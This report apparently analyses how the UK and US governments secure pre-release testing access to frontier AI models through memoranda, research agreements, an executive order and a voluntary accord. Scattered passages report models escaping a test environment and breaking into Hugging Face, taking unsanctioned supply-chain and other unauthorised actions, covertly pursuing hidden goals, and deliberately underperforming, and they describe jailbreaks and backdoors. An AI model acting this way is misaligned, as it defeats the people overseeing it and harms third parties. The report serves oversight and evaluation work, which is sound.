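# Government contracts with AI developers for pre-deployment testing access

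## Who tests unreleased AI models, and why by agreement

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Developers do most of it themselves, but governments have done some since early 2024. The United Kingdom started first, through what is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States followed later that year through a small centre in the Commerce Department, which this report calls CAISI although its name has changed twice. Both bodies concentrate on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary now.

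Only a few companies train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Most governments have no law that requires these companies to hand over a model before release, so officials who want to examine one have to ask. A testing agreement sets out the terms on which the developer grants access. It may be a signed contract or little more than a statement of intentions.

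### What testers look for, and why early

Officials in both countries worry about what a model could help its users do. The US centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its evaluations focus on risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Test results show why these risks concern officials. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on simulated cyberattacks with many steps, and its *Blog* records that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of them from beginning to end. *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, reports the institute's finding that non-experts using AI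 were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. A protocol is a set of laboratory instructions, and writing one is only one step towards making a weapon.

Developers try to block such help with safeguards, which the UK government defines as the protections that make sure AI behaves as intended (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). For example, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or add a filter that screens its answers. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of putting a request so that the safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request, and UK AISI's staff found one for every system they had tested by the end of 2025, according to a summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases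 inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some safeguards had improved a great deal, especially against biological misuse, but more capable models did not necessarily have better ones.

A tester therefore wants to measure what a model can do with its safeguards off and how much effort it takes to defeat them when they are on. The first measurement requires a version of the model that the public never gets. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026).

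Testers also look for loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot reliably stop it. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software or suppliers it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. By then, AI agents had already taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation at the institute. Its staff later traced an attempted supply-chain attack to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Testing a frontier model is evidently hazardous in itself, so a developer has good reason to ask how secure the tester's systems are.

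Governments could do much of this testing after a model is released, and sometimes they do. CAISI needed no agreement to assess Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that anyone can run a copy. But by then attackers can run a copy too. Before release, a developer can still fix a weak safeguard, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives this as a main use of UK AISI's findings. A developer that learns of a risk early can also release the model in stages. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and widened the group to 200 in June, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

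A government that discovers a problem late is left with cruder measures, such as a ban. In June 2026 the US government blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, on national security grounds and lifted the ban nearly three weeks later, as NDTV reported in *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. CAISI seems to have tested one of the blocked models only days before the ban, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Earlier testing might have settled the matter quietly, or it might have changed nothing, since Transformer attributes the decision mainly to a contest among people close to the president, in which CAISI's evaluations counted for little.

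### The two testing bodies

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established after a 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped "safety", but the centre's main role stayed much the same, FedScoop reported in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

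CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and it has had no permanent director since the summer, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer also counted a government loan, which brought the 2026 figure to about $15 million and made the British budget nearly six times as large. By Transformer's account, the administration stopped CAISI's reports assessing models in June, though an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released in the middle of that month, did appear. The Associated Press's statement that the centre had stopped publishing its research is a little too strong, since NIST was still seeking comments in December on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task.

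The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too originally had "Safety" in its name, and it has described the 2025 change to "Security" as a sign of a more focused remit. Its *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion, so it can run large tests that a less well-funded institute could not.

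### Five events, 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies took part in the session that produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), and they agreed, in the UK government's account, that governments have a role in seeing that outside testing of frontier models takes place.
- August 2024: the US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to major new models before and after release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.
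- May 2026: CAISI, which had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.
- June 2026: President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities.
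- September 2026: the leaders of six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, as set out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### What each side wants

The government wants to know what AI models can do before they are released. According to NIST, the purposes of the May 2026 agreements are information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities and international competition. Only some of this concerns safety in the ordinary sense. If officials learn in March what a model due for release in May can do, they can warn the operators of hospitals and power grids, and they can also compare American models with Chinese ones.

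Expertise is the benefit developers like to mention in public. When Anthropic signed in 2024, its co-founder Jack Clark praised the US institute's "wide expertise", according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*. The benefit is visible on the British side. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The lack of CAISI findings is only limited evidence against it, because developers decide what goes into these documents and some of CAISI's work takes place in classified settings.

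Goodwill is harder to document. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2024 that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level" (quoted in SC Media, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*). California had a contested AI safety bill at the time, and a developer that cooperated with a federal tester could reasonably hope for fewer demands from elsewhere. But cooperation does not guarantee lenient treatment. Anthropic had been a CAISI partner for almost two years when the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, blocked the company's models.

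An agreement also exposes developers to two risks, leaks and delay. An unreleased model is a commercial secret, and a copy without safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked, so the White House order subjects the access it envisages to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Delay hurts developers because competitors keep releasing models. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model before its release to other trusted partners, and the final text allows up to 30. The Mondaq briefing describes the cut as a compromise between national security and anti-regulation factions inside the administration, so the cut is good evidence of how officials weighed delay but only indirect evidence of what developers asked for.

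### Why agreement is the usual tool

The US road safety agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, as the Associated Press observed in its report on CAISI. Most countries have no equivalent for frontier models, because no statute compels developers to give officials access before release. Nobody in the US government or at the developers is legally obliged to heed CAISI, and UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers, as Transformer pointed out. Some legislatures have begun to change this, but officials who want access to a model before release generally still need the developer's agreement.

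The United States has deliberately avoided making testing compulsory. The June 2026 order rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. President Trump went further towards self-regulation with the September accord, telling reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord provides for an independent auditor but no government tester, and it sets no penalties and no rule on who chooses the auditor, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). By December the signatories had agreed to hire auditors before the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These audits may be valuable, but they do not give public officials access to unreleased models.

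Developers can face pressure even when agreements are voluntary. The ban on Mythos and Fable used export controls, which the Commerce Department can impose whether or not a developer has signed an agreement. The Mondaq briefing similarly interprets the June order as an attempt to achieve, through voluntary participation, something close to what a mandatory approval regime would. But the power to block a model does not give a government the right to examine it, and examining it requires the developer's help.

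### The comparison with roads, water and power

Governments have long depended on private firms for essential services, usually through concessions. A concession is a long contract under which a private firm builds or runs public infrastructure and collects its revenue from users or from the state. A toll-road concession may last thirty years, and nobody who signs it knows how much traffic there will be or what safety rules a later government will impose. Few firms can do the work, and changing to another one halfway through is expensive. Economists have studied how such contracts fail and how to remedy the failures. For instance, a firm may bid low and then press for better terms, or a government may cut the tolls once the road is built.

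Testing agreements raise many of the same problems. The models that CAISI will want to examine in 2028 do not exist yet, and neither do the tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found performance in some areas doubling every eight months, so a test that is hard for one model may be trivial for its successor. Suppliers are also even harder to replace than in road building. A government that falls out with one builder can in principle hire another to finish the same road, but only Anthropic can provide an unreleased Anthropic model.

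The comparison is limited in two ways. A concession holder earns its income from tolls or public payments over which the state has some control, while the state usually pays an AI developer nothing for access. A road also normally passes to the state when the concession ends, and a government that dismisses a failing operator keeps the road, but a model remains the developer's property throughout. A government dissatisfied with its access therefore has no asset to take over and usually no fee to withhold, so any remedy that relies on either needs a substitute.

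## What memoranda, research agreements and executive frameworks bind

When a government buys software, it signs a procurement contract in which the supplier agrees to deliver a described product by a stated date and the government agrees to pay a price for it. If the supplier does not deliver, the government can withhold payment and sue for its losses. Standard US federal supply terms also let it buy a substitute and charge the supplier the extra cost. The supplier is liable if it withdraws, but the government can usually cancel if it pays for the work already done.

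Governments that want to test an unreleased model have used looser arrangements: memoranda, research agreements and a framework under an executive order. In September 2026 the White House added a public pledge by developers to control and audit themselves. None of the published texts obliges a developer to hand over a particular model by a particular date. Some impose firm duties, but these tend to protect the developer's information more than the government's access.

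### The British memoranda

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of shared intentions. To decide whether one is a contract, a court would ask whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, and the title alone would not settle that. The memoranda that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in 2025 with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all expressly voluntary and not legally binding. They mostly cover other subjects, such as AI in public services, scientific research and infrastructure, and each has only a few lines on testing.

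DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most specific text. Under it, the company is to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It does not define "priority" or "technical access", or specify whether access comes before release, how long it lasts, or whether the institute gets a version without safeguards. Access one day before launch would fit the wording, and quick access afterwards might too. The memorandum has no legal force, and even if it did, an official who thought a model had arrived too late would struggle to show that the company had departed from the text.

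The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. It has no exit clause, but one is hardly necessary because either side can stop cooperating without breaking a legal duty. The 36 months are best read as how long both sides expect to cooperate.

The memorandum also creates no financial commitments, and under its terms taking part will neither help nor harm Google in any competition for public contracts. This sensibly protects rival suppliers, especially as Google is also exploring a "Gemini for Government" offer for UK departments under the same document. But it also gives up a possible source of leverage, because DSIT cannot reward good access with a contract, or hold poor access against Google in its next bid, without departing from the memorandum.

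The other two memoranda are vaguer. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the parties agree to collaborate on understanding capabilities and security risks. The collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. Even if a court could enforce that sentence, OpenAI could comply without starting the programme. Under DSIT's earlier *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and the department continue their existing research collaboration through UK AISI, but the memorandum contains no duty to give access to any model. Neither memorandum has an end date.

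All three leave room for binding agreements alongside them. Separate contracts on confidentiality or security may well exist, since a developer would want firm promises before sending an unreleased model to an outside laboratory. UK AISI has produced findings on important models, including GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, despite lacking a court remedy. The memoranda's weakness would matter more in a dispute, because the department would have very little text to rely on.

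### What CAISI has disclosed

CAISI's agreements with developers are unpublished, so outsiders must rely on announcements and press reports. Axios described the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda, which suggests they are close to the British form, but a document with that title can still contain binding clauses.

According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, the agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment after it, and other research. They support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Those evaluators regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. NIST also says the agreements are flexible enough to allow a quick response to advances in AI, and that CAISI had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match new policy directives. Flexibility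 could mean that CAISI can add a new kind of test without a new signature, or that the terms are loose. The announcement does not cover how long the agreements last, how much notice a party must give before leaving, or what happens if a developer withholds a model.

The best evidence that the agreements work is that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including evaluations of unreleased state-of-the-art models, so developers evidently do supply models. But outsiders don't know how many evaluations CAISI requested, so they can't tell what share was completed.

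CAISI's place in the government is also less settled than the announcement implied. In May the Commerce Department described the centre as industry's primary point of contact for testing. A month later the president chose an intelligence agency to lead a new testing scheme, with Commerce, acting through NIST, as one of the bodies to consult.

### Research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside party for joint research. A 1980s statute allows these contracts. CAISI signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on private data, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. They are researching ways to evaluate a model while keeping the model, the data or the test questions confidential.

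NIST publishes templates for these agreements. The general template, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), takes effect when all parties have signed, and a research plan in an appendix describes the work. In 2023 NIST also published a template for the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group of organisations that work with it on measuring and testing AI. The consortium template is the closest public example of what a binding contract between NIST and a developer looks like.

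The agreement's central duty is only to make "reasonable efforts", so a party that tries and fails has not breached the agreement. To win a claim, the other party would have to show that the effort was unreasonably small. This is hard to prove in research, because failure is common and the people who know how hard a team tried are usually its own members.

NIST pays its partners no federal funds under the template, so the government cannot withhold payment, a buyer's simplest remedy, if a partner performs badly.

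The template's clauses on information are firmer. They protect proprietary information and require a 30-day review before publication. These duties are easier to enforce than a promise of effort because a leak or a premature paper can be dated and documented. Thirty days is a reasonable wait for an academic paper but would be a long one for a warning about an AI model. If testers finished their work a week before launch, the public could be using the model for three weeks before the review period ended.

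The template also contains an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. This could matter if joint work injured someone outside the agreement, but it would not compensate the government if a developer never provided its model, the loss a tester has most reason to worry about.

Changes to the contract require a formal amendment, and NIST applies this rule strictly. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, when a member wants to add someone to its project team, NIST issues a separate amendment, which a representative with legal authority must sign. The new person cannot take part until NIST has returned the completed document. A group that writes standards over several years can tolerate this process, but it would be too slow for a tester who learns of a model launch two weeks beforehand. This may be one reason CAISI wanted more flexible terms for its own agreements.

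Any party may leave on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, which limits every other term of the contract. If a developer promised access to its next model and then changed its mind, it could give notice two months before launch and be free of the promise a month before launch. The government would have a claim only for failures that occurred before the notice period ended.

The consortium template does not govern the tests that CAISI runs on frontier models. Clause 4.6 leaves national-security testing of specific models to separate agreements, so the template's 30-day notice period for leaving may not apply to OpenAI's agreement with CAISI, for example. The template is also out of date. NIST renamed the consortium in May 2026 and sent draft amendments to its original members. The amended agreement limits members to a fixed public statement about their participation, which includes a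 line that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium.

Another published NIST form, the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, does cover the testing of submitted models. ARIA is a research programme in which outside organisations provide language-model dialogue systems for NIST to assess. Under the agreement, NIST will not use the programme to test systems for oversight, reporting or certification, so a developer that takes part can be fairly confident that a bad result will not become a regulatory finding. After the ban on Mythos and Fable, it is important for developers to know whether CAISI's agreements contain a similar limit.

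### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs federal officials and places no duty on developers. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to build a testing scheme, with leading roles for the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The scheme starts with a classified benchmarking process that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that gave excellent help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out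 that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them. A developer can ask the government to assess a model still in development, but the order doesn't require it to.

If a model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". These are organisations that receive a model early, for instance to repair weaknesses in their own systems, and the developer chooses them in collaboration with the government. Press accounts often simplify this to 30 days before release, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* does, but public release can come much later. If the order had applied when Anthropic gave Mythos to its first outside users in April 2026, the government's period would have begun in March at the earliest and ended when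 those users received the model, regardless of when the public did. The 30 days are a maximum, so the text would also allow a developer to offer only three.

The president cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the text of an earlier draft. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). The final version, which he signed without a ceremony, set a period of 30 days instead of the reported 90. Fortune noted that the industry might have found a longer period too burdensome.

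The order gives developers few rights either. It does not specify the protections it promises for a developer's model, and Ropes & Gray advised companies to examine those terms before opting in, since the details were still open to negotiation. Those terms matter because, under section 5, the order creates no right that a party could enforce in court against the United States. A developer whose model leaked from a government computer would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law. A president could also revoke the order quickly, as President Trump did with President Biden's order on AI in January 2025.

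### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a briefing on 4 August. Three of the four had commented on a draft, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which cites Axios. Companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join the framework without having read it.

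A White House official said the criteria for covered models, and the methods for assessing them, would go only to the developers and researchers who need them. According to tportal, the official added that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. At least part of the secrecy therefore seems to be a choice rather than a legal requirement.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, since hostile governments could learn from them which capabilities American officials fear most. It is less clear that secrecy prevents cheating, because the developers with a motive to train a model around the tests are among the people who may see them. Neither concern is a reason to withhold the ordinary terms from the public, such as how long a review takes or how the government protects a model. *Five Questions the US Government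 Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites export controls on encryption as a precedent. The government published the key lengths that triggered those rules so companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified.

The framework was still secret in September. Neither the administration nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman mentioned it, calling the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the text. The White House had not done so by mid-October and appears not to have done so by early December.

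According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because all three developers that signed memoranda with DSIT are American or American-owned. If they agreed to such a restriction with the US government, the British memoranda would give UK AISI no legal basis for objecting.

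### Is the review a licence in practice?

The order's clause on mandatory licensing only prevents officials from using section 3 as their authority to require a licence, meaning official approval before an activity can begin. The clause does not remove powers they hold under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those.

The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days after the order and used one of these powers. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with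 us". By the time Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. At that point, only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5.

Critics conclude that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy argues that the process before August relied on government pressure, and that developers probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She cites the shutdown and the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which only selected users could access for the first two weeks.

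The shutdown shows that Commerce can stop a model at very short notice, but not that a developer must submit one first. Fable 5 was already in use, the framework did not yet exist, and the government acted after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The terms for lifting the controls are better evidence for the critics' view, because Anthropic accepted duties about future models to get permission for present ones. A clear test would be for a developer to decline a review and release its model anyway. No such case is public, though under the present disclosure rules one could have occurred without outsiders noticing.

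Ropes & Gray described a slower way for the order to gain some legal force without any change to its wording. When most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, taking part can become the standard of care, meaning the level of caution others expect from a responsible company. A developer that skipped the review might then have to explain itself to customers and investors, or to a court hearing a claim about harm from the model.

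The scheme is in one respect worse for developers than a licence, because a developer that cooperates under the order has no published criteria to meet and no assurance that it may sell the model afterwards, while a licence holder knows the conditions and can usually challenge a refusal. An agreement with one part of the government also does not reliably restrain the others. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, when the company had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department.

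### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is shorter and less formal than any of the documents above. Its text fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The president signed the accord, as did leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

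Each company commits to four layers of control, and Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the wording. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers.

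President Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", and say they are committed to the controls either way.

The promises became somewhat more definite on 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. By the end of 2026, each company is to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to Reuters. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has announced an auditor on time, which is more than they can see of the August framework.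 They will find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit.

President Biden obtained similar voluntary pledges from many of the same companies in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the Biden administration knew at the time they would not be enough and therefore followed them with an executive order. Sanger sees one advance in the new accord, a commitment to place outside experts inside the development process with the power to raise an alarm, but the quoted text of the third layer refers only to independent assessments.

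The accord could still have indirect legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the commission could plausibly treat the statement as deceptive. Keeping the promise could also create legal risk, because the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and Crowell & Moring warned that such meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

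### The forms beside a procurement contract

| Form | What the developer owes | Term and exit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK memoranda | Google DeepMind: "priority technical access". Anthropic: continued research collaboration. OpenAI: collaboration that "may include" more information sharing | 36 months for Google DeepMind, no stated term for the others; either side can stop at any time | None in court |
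| CAISI testing agreements | Terms unpublished; in practice, models before release, often with reduced safeguards | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| CRADA (NIST's 2023 consortium template) | Reasonable efforts on joint research; protection of confidential information. National-security tests of specific models need a separate agreement | 30 days' notice, no reason needed | A contract claim, easier to prove for a leak than for a lack of effort |
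| Executive Order 14409 and the August 2026 framework | Nothing compulsory under the order; those who opt in may give up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners | A president can revoke the order; the framework's exit terms are unpublished | None under the order, but agencies keep other powers, such as export controls |
| White House accord | Four layers of internal control and audit; no government access to models | No term in the quoted text; a company can stop without breaching a contract | None in court for breaking the pledge itself |
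| Procurement contract | A described product by a stated date, in return for a price | The supplier must finish; the government can usually end the contract early if it pays for work done | Withheld payment, damages, the extra cost of a substitute |

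## What access to a model or a company consists of

Google DeepMind's memorandum with the British government promises "priority technical access" without defining it. A definition would have to specify which model and version testers get, which safeguards are on or off, and how testers reach the model and for how many days. It would also have to specify which documents and staff they can consult and who may publish the findings.

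*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the terms of access into access to the model, information about it, and time. More of one does not always make up for too little of another. In the paper's example, a tester who has all of a model's training data could still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off, if they could search for it only by typing in requests.

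### Which model, and which version

A planned launch usually triggers pre-release testing. But developers also use models internally, often their most capable ones, and a tester whose access depends on a planned launch may never see these. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agreement that covered only upcoming releases would have given a government no right to examine a model at that stage.

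A model can keep changing until launch, so the tester may examine a different version from the one the public gets. With OpenAI's recent GPT-5.5, UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so it could not tell whether the repair worked. A clause requiring a working copy of the release version some days before launch would address this, although the developer would have to stop making changes sooner.

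Testers who see only the final version of a model can miss problems too. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues cite research on models that covertly pursue goals other than the user's. This behaviour can increase during training and then become hidden, for instance because the model has learned to word its reasoning innocuously. Copies saved earlier in training, known as checkpoints, could reveal the change.

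The agreement also has to specify whether the tester gets only the model or the whole product. A product adds tools, filters and ordinary software, each of which can have faults. Some of the most serious flaws CAISI has found in an OpenAI product lay partly in conventional software, and a test of the model alone would have missed them.

### Safeguards and the way in

A tester with access only to the protected model may mistake a refusal for an inability. The tester still needs that version, though, to measure how much effort an attacker would need to bypass its protections. For some kinds of request, the UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

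Partly protected models are also useful for testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected. OpenAI switched off selected protections so that UK AISI could examine parts of its safeguards separately.

With what specialists call black-box access, a tester types requests into the model's ordinary interface and reads the answers. This kind of testing can miss rare dangerous answers. If a model gives one in every 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it, but the public, making ten million attempts, would see it about a thousand times. If the developer also shares the model's log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text, the tester can estimate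 how probable a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may score low on a test because it cannot do the task, is refusing, or is deliberately underperforming, and a tester who can read the reasoning is better able to tell which. The reasoning is imperfect evidence, because training can make a model less open in it, but it is easy for developers to provide and testers value it.

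Fine-tuning is brief extra training on data that the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so a tester who cannot do it may underestimate what the model can do. This matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves or when the developer plans to publish the weights.

White-box access, the deepest form, lets testers observe and alter the calculations inside a model. Researchers working on openly published models have used it to find harmful behaviour and deliberate underperformance that questioning had missed. According to the January paper by Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed commercial models, so its value there is a reasonable inference. A developer can provide white-box access without sending anyone the weights, by letting testers run the necessary operations through an interface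 while the model stays on the developer's servers.

### Days, documents and the right to publish

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have often given evaluators far less. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed. The White House framework allows up to 30 days, or about 21 business days, which is close to the European minimum.

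A longer testing period causes delay, and over 20 business days the developer may change the model so much that early results no longer apply. The starting date also matters. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK testing before release, so UK AISI had no chance to influence its safeguards before launch. Even a long testing period is of little use if the tester has too little computing power.

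Documents help a tester decide where to look. Anthropic gave government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content rules, and found that this let them concentrate on promising areas. A tester without the developer's own results may also be unable to tell whether its findings are unusual. METR, an independent evaluator, once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. Staff can also tell testers things that nobody has written down, such as which safeguard the engineers distrust.

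These terms affect each other. A tester with only a week will not read a thousand pages, so a short deadline reduces the value of extensive disclosure. Access to log-probabilities can partly compensate for a short deadline, because testers then need fewer attempts to get a reasonably precise estimate.

Without publication rights, the developer decides which findings reach customers and other governments. In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosure, from publishing nothing, to stating only that a review took place, to publishing a summary or a detailed report. They discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use it when the findings were bad. Stronger terms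 are possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a report on frontier risks that METR could publish without their approval.

### Three levels of access

The January paper combines these terms into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. Their names are abbreviations of "Access Level".

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
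|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box use of the model, including checkpoints and versions without safety training; visible reasoning; filters on or off | Broad description of training data; the standing instructions the model receives; the developer's statements about its own tests; how its safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model selects its words, and the filters' responses | Detailed testing methods and the settings of the released product | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in capability |
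| AL3 | White-box access to the model and full access to its filters | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

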